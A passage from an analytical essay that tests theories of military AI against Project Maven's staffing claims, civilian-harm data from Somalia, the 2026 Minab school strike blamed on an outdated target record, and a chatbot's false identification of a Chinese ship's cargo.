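Lindsay's pessimism is most convincing on goals and on change. A program that detects credit-card fraud eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, and according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the 2017 article, developers can train such programs on hundreds of millions of examples. An army may never learn whether a strike shortened a war or prolonged it. Lindsay observes that armies then tend to measure their own performance, such as how many targets they hit. A machine can learn to improve that figure without bringing victory closer. If AI also speeds up war, as its supporters expect, what each system has learned will go out of date sooner.

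Tolerance of error depends on the mission. Commanders accept that some bombs will miss, so a targeting program can be useful without being perfect. They accept far less error in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue. The Strategic Defense Initiative was an extreme case, since a single warhead that got through could destroy a city. For ordinary strikes, an army can raise its tolerance by caring less about mistakes. It would then meet this condition for automation more easily, but more civilians would be harmed.

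The condition about long reasoning is now the most outdated. Wladawsky-Berger (2018), a technology writer, quotes the original wording, in which machine learning is described as less effective at long chains of reasoning that rely on common sense. That was a fair description in 2017. Language models can now work through long problems in mathematics and software, and they draw on broad knowledge beyond what they are given for a task. But much of this progress has come in fields where a computer can check the answer. It is less certain to carry over to command decisions, because those often have no correct answer to check against.

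AI's ability to explain its recommendations has improved less than it seems. A language model can write a fluent justification for a recommendation, but the text may not describe how the model reached it. That text may be enough for a staff officer who wants arguments to consider, but it is less useful to a court-martial trying to establish why a commander ordered a strike.

### Can the theory be wrong?

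Armies already use automated sensors, armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to attack. Lindsay argues that these succeed because automation works when a military problem is stable and bounded and the organization has settled procedures for it. Even wars contain some problems of this kind, because geography, shared infrastructure and common practices restrict what both sides do. He thinks automation is promising for logistics, administration, medicine and intelligence analysis.

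Lindsay's 2020 book on information technology and military power used the Battle of Britain as its example of a good match between a military problem and the system used to handle it. In 1940 the Royal Air Force had a fairly clear problem, defending an island against bombers, and it built a centralized system that combined radar, intercepted signals and reports from 1,000 observation posts. His example of a bad match was US special operations forces in Iraq, which used fixed procedures for raids in an irregular conflict that called for a different approach. He added that good matches don't last, because the enemy responds to a successful system by changing the problem. The force then improvises and eventually standardizes again.

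The theory is therefore hard to refute, as the table of military tasks was, because its defenders can blame any failure on an enemy who changed the problem. Grossman points out in *Book Review* that Lindsay concedes that causes can run in both directions, since a force's methods also shape the problem its enemy poses. Grossman, who introduced a set of largely favorable reviews of the book, thought its four cases were too different to compare properly. Derek Reveron, another contributor, wanted to see how conventional forces had fared in the same part of Iraq at the same time. He also asked whether the special operations case showed a failure of military strategy more than a failure to handle information.

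None of the reviewers says the theory cannot be refuted, and their complaints show that a proper test would need to compare similar forces facing the same problem with different systems. Reveron also suggested trying the theory in war games and exercises, where researchers could arrange such comparisons.

Researchers could use the eight conditions to rate the tasks beforehand, as Brynjolfsson (2018) did for 18,156 civilian work tasks in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*. That study found that machine learning suits some tasks in most occupations but could fully automate few occupations. Gains usually required employers to redesign the job. A military version could record how many labeled examples exist for a task, how often the enemy changes tactics, and how often two officers disagree about the same case. Lindsay would be wrong if automation did equally well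 on poorly rated tasks without extra people to support it.

Golden Dome could provide part of such a test. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* describes four stages for the space-based interceptors, the last to show that they work within the wider system. If Parnas's reasoning still holds, the software should do well against targets its designers know about and much worse when testers keep the targets and decoys secret. Similar results in both cases would be evidence against his reasoning. No exercise can fully reproduce a large nuclear attack, so even a good result would leave some doubt.

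Lindsay's description of the technology needs more revision than his account of institutions. He classed general AI as science fiction, and he wrote in 2023 that all the AI then attracting attention, including text generators, was narrow, automated prediction. By general AI he meant machines with superhuman autonomy, which it is still reasonable to doubt. But "narrow" no longer describes systems that can translate a document, write software, plan a task of many steps and use other programs to carry it out. Even if they still work by predicting the next piece of text, we can't tell from that which parts of a decision they can take over. If planning now counts as prediction, saying that AI only predicts no longer puts much of a limit on what it can do.

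Parnas noticed a similar problem with the term "AI" in 1985. People apply it to tasks that seem to need intelligence, he wrote, and stop once they understand how the program works. The economists' "judgment" can also come to cover fewer tasks unless they say now which ones it includes. Two of Lindsay's obstacles remain however they define it. A more capable model still has no reliable way to know what an unseen decoy looks like, and it can't by itself make allied governments agree on what they are fighting for. But it might cope better with surprises than a system trained for a single task, which would weaken Lindsay's claim that unstable problems are a poor fit for machines.

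## Project Maven: how many people machine targeting needs

The US military has used Project Maven, its main AI program for finding targets, in combat since December 2017. Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted that armies adopting AI would become more complex and more dependent on skilled people. The best-known claim about Maven is that about 20 soldiers using its software can match an Iraq War targeting team of more than 2,000 staff. This seems to contradict their prediction.

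### From drone video to a targeting system

In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones filmed more than trained analysts could watch, and some of the footage went unwatched. Satellites made the shortage of analysts worse. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

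In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to apply machine learning to the problem and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, in charge. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a company that makes software for combining and analyzing data, took over and remains the main contractor.

The programs could learn only from images that people had labeled. By December 2017, people had labeled 150,000 by hand, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The first models also learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The military began using these models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, drawing on a book about the program by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

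The program then expanded from analyzing video to choosing targets for artillery. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations and found an ally in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army force that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed the software through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. At the corps's base in 2020, an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a target, an old tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

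The current version, the Maven Smart System, is a decision-support system that puts all this on one map. It marks objects on the screen and suggests weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Together, that article and the accounts from Probasco and CSIS give a fairly complete list of who does what.

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
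| Gather data | Combines the feeds, 179 of them at US Central Command in 2024 | Operate the sensors and agree to share what they collect |
| Find objects | Draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones | Check the labels |
| Choose targets | Searches thousands of detections for patterns | Decide which targets are lawful and which come first |
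| Pair with a weapon | Ranks options by time, distance and fuel | Pick one |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse |
| Assess the damage | Shows the sensor feed and stores reports | Decide whether the strike worked |

People still make every decision in the table, at least formally. The 20-person claim is about how many of them it takes.

### Where the 20-person claim comes from

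The claim first appeared in Probasco's report, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published in August 2024. Probasco wrote that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the Iraq War's "time-critical targeting cell", which dealt with targets that might soon move or disappear. The corps's cell had "roughly 20 people", while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

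Probasco studied how the corps and its contractors built the software, and the report leaves out operational details because the system is still in use. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The report gives no source for the comparison with the Iraq cell and doesn't specify the measure of performance, which could be the number of targets handled in a day, the time from detection to firing, or the share of targets that were valid. Matching the Iraq cell's speed on a few targets would be a much smaller achievement than matching its output. The corps also achieved its result in exercises, where no real enemy was hiding and mistakes killed nobody.

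The two headcounts may also cover different kinds of people. The 20 were in the cell, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from" 2,000 people, some of whom may have supported it from elsewhere.

Later accounts state the claim more firmly without adding evidence. CSIS quotes it as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. A 2026 report from CSET itself says the 20 people accomplished what "had required" 2,000, and Tom's Hardware describes the matching performance as comparable "targeting output". The figure of 1,000 an hour similarly went from a goal to a claimed capability. In 2024 the Army's leaders hoped that firing units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* correctly reported this as a goal. By March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Vice Admiral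 Frank Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was telling a Palantir conference that Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour, though generating a recommendation takes far less work than making a good decision about it.

O'Callaghan himself gave a more modest figure on a podcast, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, which cites The Economist. He said that in a classified study, planning a campaign as large as the Iraq War took a tenth as many people with Maven, and that the system has improved since. Both ratios could be right, because planning a whole operation is a different task from running a targeting cell.

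Cukor, Maven's founder, said in 2026 that before the program, staff spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that were true of a cell of 2,000, the analysis would have taken the equivalent of 60 people. The figure is a loose remark, but it makes it plausible that the work could be done with far fewer people without cutting the analysis short.

Much of the saving in staff seems not to have come from prediction. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Ordinary software that connects those systems would save that work even without machine learning. The economic theory concerns what happens when prediction gets cheaper, so a smaller targeting cell is weaker evidence against it than it first appears.

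### The people outside the cell

Probasco's report also describes many people left out of the count of 20. At least 21 software and AI companies worked on the system, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, found suppliers and replaced them as needs changed. Another, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests. The program sometimes gave several companies the same task to compare their results. Some companies accepted a loss or began work before they had a contract, so even the program's budget would understate the labor.

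Engineers from Palantir worked beside soldiers in exercises and went with them on deployments abroad. When changing weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases they switched algorithms off. Parnas thought a missile-defense war would leave no time for this kind of repair in the field. It fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that troops would have to assess data and adjust their systems. Probasco also gives much of the credit to a few "trilingual" leaders, who understood military operations, technology and government contracting. Such people are hard to find, and the report recommends that the Pentagon create career paths that develop them.

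Labeling also grew beyond the 150,000 images of 2017. The current models learned from millions of labeled images, according to Tom's Hardware. The count of people also leaves out those who operate drones and satellites and intercept signals. The Iraq cell depended on such people too, so omitting them from both counts would affect the comparison only if Maven has led the military to collect more.

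Nobody has published a headcount for all this work, so we can't say how much of the saving it cancels. That also depends on how many cells share the software, so a fair comparison has to include the growth in Maven's use. As an invented example, suppose 5,000 people build and maintain the software. If 100 cells of 20 people use it, each cell needs 70 people once its share of those workers is counted, which is far below 2,000. If only two cells use it, each needs 2,520, which is more than 2,000.

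### More users and more offices

The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. Tom's Hardware reports that this was four times the number in March 2024. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Spreading the cost of building the software over that many users strengthens the case for a real saving.

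Most of the 100,000 users presumably already had jobs in the military and received an account, so the growth doesn't show that AI needs more people, but it does show that AI hasn't confined targeting to a few small cells. The Pentagon is extending the system to every command and to the National Guard Bureau, and NATO has bought a version. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports further uses in logistics, readiness and budgeting.

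It is harder to say whether the organization has become more complex. Users' work has become simpler because one system has replaced "six, eight, ten" others, as Stanley says in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). But more offices now have to agree. Responsibility for Maven began in the Pentagon's intelligence office, was split between two agencies in 2022, and moved to Stanley's office in 2026. The shift towards artillery also caused friction, because money intended for intelligence analysis went to another community.

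According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its larger plan to link the sensors and commanders of all the services. The auditors also found duplicated work and restrictive rules on sharing data. But the Pentagon had problems like these long before Maven, so they are weak evidence that AI made the Pentagon more complex.

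The evidence on data is stronger. CSET's 2026 report examined two other jobs that similar software could speed up, resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning each day's air sorties. It concluded that the main obstacle in both was getting the data rather than writing the software. Units keep much of the data the software would need in PowerPoint slides and custom spreadsheets. As Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect, better software has made badly kept records a more serious problem. In September 2026, Stanley similarly admitted that the military is good at tactical uses but not at understanding its "entire data architecture", from suppliers to the front.

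The theory leaves out some scarce inputs. Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centers. The military also depended on one company, Anthropic, for the language models in Maven. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove the company's model. Tom's Hardware cites analysts who think the removal could take up to 18 months. Pentagon staff and soldiers can't easily do this work, so the military now also depends on people at a few outside firms.

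### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Hvylya, also citing her book, puts the figure at 100 a day before Maven. CSIS cites an anonymous official in the book who credits image recognition with a tenfold increase and language models with a further fivefold increase. These figures agree, but they all come from the same book.

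None of these accounts defines "processing" a target. It can't mean striking it, because Stanley's figure for the Iran campaign, 13,000 targets in 38 days, is only about 340 a day. The number of identified targets may therefore have stopped limiting the pace of strikes, but the figures don't show whether the new limit was weapons, aircraft, human decisions or a lack of targets worth hitting.

Language models also do work that image recognition could not. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. Inferring an enemy's intention is prediction in the economists' sense, so the theory implies that people who do this work will lose value as Maven gets better at it.

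Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who doubted the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the system had picked them. Officials insist that commanders always make the final decision, and accepting a suggested target is not the same as ordering a strike. But if a commander relies on a list that the targeter has barely checked, the commander's approval is a weaker check than it seems.

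This is one person's account, and it doesn't include the machine's error rate. If the machine was right 99 times in 100, accepting its suggestions quickly may have been a sensible use of limited attention, as in the economists' model where a person leaves some cases to the machine. If it was right 6 times in 10, the targeter was approving many bad suggestions. He could be an example of automation bias, but this account alone can't show it, and experiments on officers are a better test.

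The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would make careful checking difficult. In a cell of 20, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, assuming nobody did anything else and each decision needed only one person. Some suggestions are easy to dismiss, and rules could cover others. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either.

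The military also plans to remove some human steps. Whitworth announced that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no people involved in writing or distributing it. He wanted to use such intelligence for more than targeting.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

If faster targeting meant less checking, the effect might appear in civilian deaths. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, and the news site The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of Somalia on 18 November 2026. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, and Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the figures.

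| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of about 0.4 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small enough that the rise could be due to chance.

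The government also loosened its rules for strikes shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. In the economists' terms, the government changed its prespecified judgment about how much risk to civilians was acceptable. That change could have produced more strikes and deaths even without AI.

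Maven may have added to the effect by finding more targets, but the military keeps secret which strikes used it, so the analysis can't separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change. The Intercept acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". A better test would compare the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months after Maven arrived, or use a country where the rules changed but the military did not use Maven.

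Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing The Guardian, reports that US Africa Command has confirmed only 6 civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170. In response to the analysis, Palantir said its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the data don't show that it increased harm either. Manson reports that first-generation models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the training footage came from. Her remark that "the operational risks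 of messing up weren't as high" there is more telling. Mistakes in Somalia had less serious consequences for the military than mistakes elsewhere, which made it an easier place to use an unreliable system.

During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost an arm, and two friends riding with him died. He said they were on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven was right that there was a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it, and detecting more vehicles does not provide that information. According to Airwars, officials eventually admitted that one civilian died in US strikes in Iraq in 2024 that the military publicly linked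 to Maven.

### Did the work disappear, move or get skipped?

Nobody needs to move detections between systems by hand anymore, and software does much of the first search through images. These tasks were probably a large share of the old workload, so Maven very likely lets a targeting cell do the same work with far fewer people. If Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction means that each target will need more labor, Maven is evidence against it.

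Other work moved to labelers, testers, engineers and the people who negotiate access to data. These jobs are more technical, and many are outside the military. This fits the prediction, since the system works only as long as skilled people maintain it. But the need for such people grows much more slowly than the number of targets, because thousands of users can share one piece of software.

The evidence that people are skipping checks is thinner, because it rests mainly on the targeter's account and on how little time the Army's goal would leave. Still, the military has been cutting the number of people who might catch errors. Tom's Hardware cites the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, which found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office and closed its center for protecting civilians. An army can always save labor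 by checking less, and this would look like a gain in efficiency if only headcount were measured. To let outsiders distinguish real gains from reduced checking, the Pentagon would need to publish how many people, including contractors, each strike requires, how often reviewers reject the machine's suggestions, and how often accepted suggestions turn out to be wrong.

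## The 2026 air campaign against Iran and the Minab school strike

In Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven on a far larger scale than in exercises or in Somalia. On the first day they also destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab, apparently because an old record listed the school as part of a military base. The campaign is a chance to test Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that data matter more once AI makes prediction easier. If they are right, bad data should limit what faster targeting achieves.

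### A thousand targets in a day

Israel attacked Iran at the same time as the United States, and the two countries divided the targets by region and type, as Stewart and Ali of Reuters report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, generated and prioritized about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. They say this was more than double the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, which makes the first day about three times as busy as the average day after it.

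These counts are less precise than they appear. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. If the software generated about 1,000 targets and the military hit about 1,000, staff would have rejected almost none, so the two numbers are more likely versions of one rough figure. The total is also ambiguous, because Stanley spoke of 13,000 targets, and one target can take several strikes.

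The comparison with 2003 doesn't show how much of the speed came from AI. The size of an opening attack also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range, how many weapons each target needs, and how long planners have had to build their list. The United States chose the date of this attack. It had also kept a file on the Minab site for years, which suggests that at least part of the list came from existing records rather than from new detections by software.

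Staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that Central Command also uses Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, though the command declined to discuss specific systems. The public figures don't show how many of the first day's targets a language model suggested and how many it only sorted.

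### The school and its file

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that Iranian officials have claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, and quotes an Iranian-American journalist who said nobody outside the government had confirmed those numbers.

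The timing is also unclear. Fox News mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions researcher told Stewart and Ali that images and video suggested simultaneous or nearly simultaneous hits on the school and the compound beside it. A 40-minute gap might have given someone time to notice the mistake.

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian military force that reports to the supreme leader. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Commercial satellite images fit this account, showing the new walls and entrances apparently finished by 2017 and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. The school also had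 its own website.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed the building as part of the base. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the military's preliminary finding that Central Command officers had used the agency's outdated data to set the coordinates. The record had been wrong for about a decade. At least one American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting.

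American officials have been slow to discuss the strike in public. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, President Trump first blamed Iran, later said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings. On 13 March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead an investigation. CNN later reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. By September, the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released the report.

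Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials, and some of the reports share an origin. The Los Angeles Times account of the investigation matches the one that Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* credits to Bloomberg, so the two count as one piece of reporting. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) is separate confirmation. Its reporters spoke to more than a dozen people and concluded that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike.

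| Question | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Did American missiles hit the school? | Preliminary military finding, reported by several news organizations; UN investigators | Firm, though Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| Was the target record out of date? | Officials' accounts and public satellite images | Firm |
| Did staff ignore warnings to recheck old intelligence? | Three sources who spoke to CNN | Alleged |
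| Did staff rely too much on Maven? | Officials involved in the investigation | Alleged; Palantir denies that there is evidence of a software fault |
| Did AI mistake the school for a base? | No public evidence; the wrong label came from an older record | Unsupported |
| How many people died? | Counts from about 150 to 180 | Disputed; Washington has confirmed no figure |

### Who checked the target

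Every proposed target passes through the military's "kill chain", which has traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. These people don't provide independent checks if they all work from the same record. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard will reasonably conclude that it is a lawful target. Only someone who looked at a recent image or searched for the school's name would have learned anything new.

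The civilian-harm staff might have done that, because their work includes mapping where civilians live and gather. Hegseth's cuts removed about 90 percent of these staff across several teams, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the investigation blamed the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times reported that it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

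*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the officials knew that some of their information was stale and accepted the risk. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that some staff expected Maven to flag stale information and assumed it was current if no warning appeared. Both could be true if different people saw different screens, but commanders would have to enforce warnings that staff ignore, whereas missing warnings call for better software or training.

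### How much of this was AI

Three US senators wrote a letter referring to reports of "an AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data" at Minab, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Another senator, Kirsten Gillibrand, said there was "no reason to believe" AI had any role in targeting in the war, but she wanted to know for certain, according to *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* from Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet with an interest in the subject.

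Gillibrand's doubt goes too far if the officials' accounts are right. People involved in the investigation said that staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and that the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. By these accounts Maven handled the record, but it isn't public whether a model or a person ranked the site highly. The software didn't create the error, because the building's label was wrong before Central Command had Maven.

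The case for blaming AI rests on how people used it. Officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to catch stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that users often come to believe a tool does more than the contract specifies. This resembles automation bias, but here staff may have relied on the software for a check it never made.

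Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it. One person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This complicates the argument that AI makes people more necessary, because the company responded to a missing human check with more software. But nobody has published how many anomalies the feature catches or misses, and someone still has to act on its warnings.

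### Was there time to check?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on this problem, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), in Washington on 16 September. The commission is a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but cannot pass bills. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warnings that human approval may not guarantee control over decisions that AI supports.

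Central Command put together the first day's target list before the war began, so the rate of striking, a thousand targets in 24 hours or one every 86 seconds, was not the rate of checking. The main time pressure came in the last days of February, when the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalizing targets.

Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check takes two hours, including a recent satellite image and a search for public information about the site. Checking a thousand targets would then take 2,000 hours. Ten people working 12 hours a day would finish in about 17 days, while one person would need about 167. At that rate, Central Command could have checked the whole list with a modest team and a few weeks' notice, or in less time with a larger team.

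It also didn't have to check every target equally. A rule could require a new image of any building whose record is more than five years old, and software could apply that rule to the whole list in seconds. Such a rule is prespecified judgment used as a safeguard. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting platform already contained something similar, and officials chose not to follow it.

A slower force can lose its chance to hit a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but the building in Minab had been standing for years. Planners had a good reason to hit many sites at once, since they would lose surprise after the first day, but they could have verified fixed sites long before. The witnesses' warning is therefore strongest for moving targets and those that turn up during a campaign. For the school, the haste came from a political decision, and staff cuts made it worse.

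The law of war requires attackers to check a target when feasible, and the public images are strong evidence that the United States could have done so here. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The finding isn't binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians.

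### The ship that was not carrying a nuclear program

The other well-known AI incident of the war nearly led to a confrontation with China. CNN first reported it on 18 September 2026, citing four people familiar with the incident. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes CNN's report in detail.

In the spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst missed the error and used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which commanders treated like any other. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding team was getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, found that a chatbot had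 misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which summarizes CNN's report, also cites the four anonymous sources and no official account. Later retellings have added details, such as the claim in Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* that the components were on their way to Iran. The fuller accounts of CNN's report don't mention this.

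If CNN's sources are right, AI caused this error, unlike the one at Minab. In the economists' terms, the chatbot made a bad prediction. Bad data may have contributed, because a manifest can describe an ordinary industrial part in a way that makes it look suspicious, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the manifest. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat machine prediction as low-cost and reasonably good wherever the data are good. But a chatbot will also produce fluent answers where the data are bad, and those answers may show no sign of the problem.

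The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A formal intelligence report normally takes some effort to produce, so commanders treat its format as a sign that a trained person stands behind the contents. When software can produce the format in seconds, it is little evidence that anyone checked. Commanders then need another way to find out, such as a note of which statements came from a model and who confirmed them. According to CNN's sources, cited in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, similar errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

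People did stop this mistake, but they stopped it very late and the stakes were unusual, so it gives only limited support to the view that AI leaves a need for careful humans. An armed boarding of a Chinese ship is the kind of order that makes officials check the evidence carefully. The school was one entry among a thousand, and it's doubtful that anyone gave it the same attention.

### A new problem or an old one

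These cases can be read as confirming the theory, because the software worked quickly and the results were only as good as the information they were based on. Another reading is that armies have always kept bad records, and that AI has little to do with it.

Good evidence for the second reading comes from a strike before modern AI that, apart from the software, was very close to what happened at Minab. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases for checking targets did not have its new address. An intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand, but the mission went ahead.

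So AI wasn't necessary for the Minab strike, and a planner in 2003 with the same file might well have chosen the same building. The theory is that bad data do more harm once other steps become fast, not that AI creates bad data. As an invented example, suppose one record in 1,000 contains a mistake as serious as the one at Minab and nobody catches it. A force that strikes 100 targets will probably hit none of these mistaken targets, while a force that strikes 13,000 will hit about 13. The same error rate then does far more damage, even if the software makes no mistakes of its own.

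Both readings are therefore partly right, but the theory needs some correction. Data on Minab was available, since the United States had an analyst's note and anyone could have bought the satellite images, but the work of updating records and connecting databases failed. Lindsay has stressed this kind of institutional work, but the table of military tasks leaves it out. The strike also has little to do with judgment in the narrow sense. Presumably no one in the chain thought that destroying a school was worthwhile, so a clearer view of the payoffs would not have helped anyone who believed the building was a base.

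Poor data did not slow the campaign down either. American forces hit their thousand targets, including the school. If data quality had limited the number of strikes, staff would have held back targets with old records until someone checked them. It seems they went ahead and accepted the risk, so the poor data lowered the quality of the strikes.

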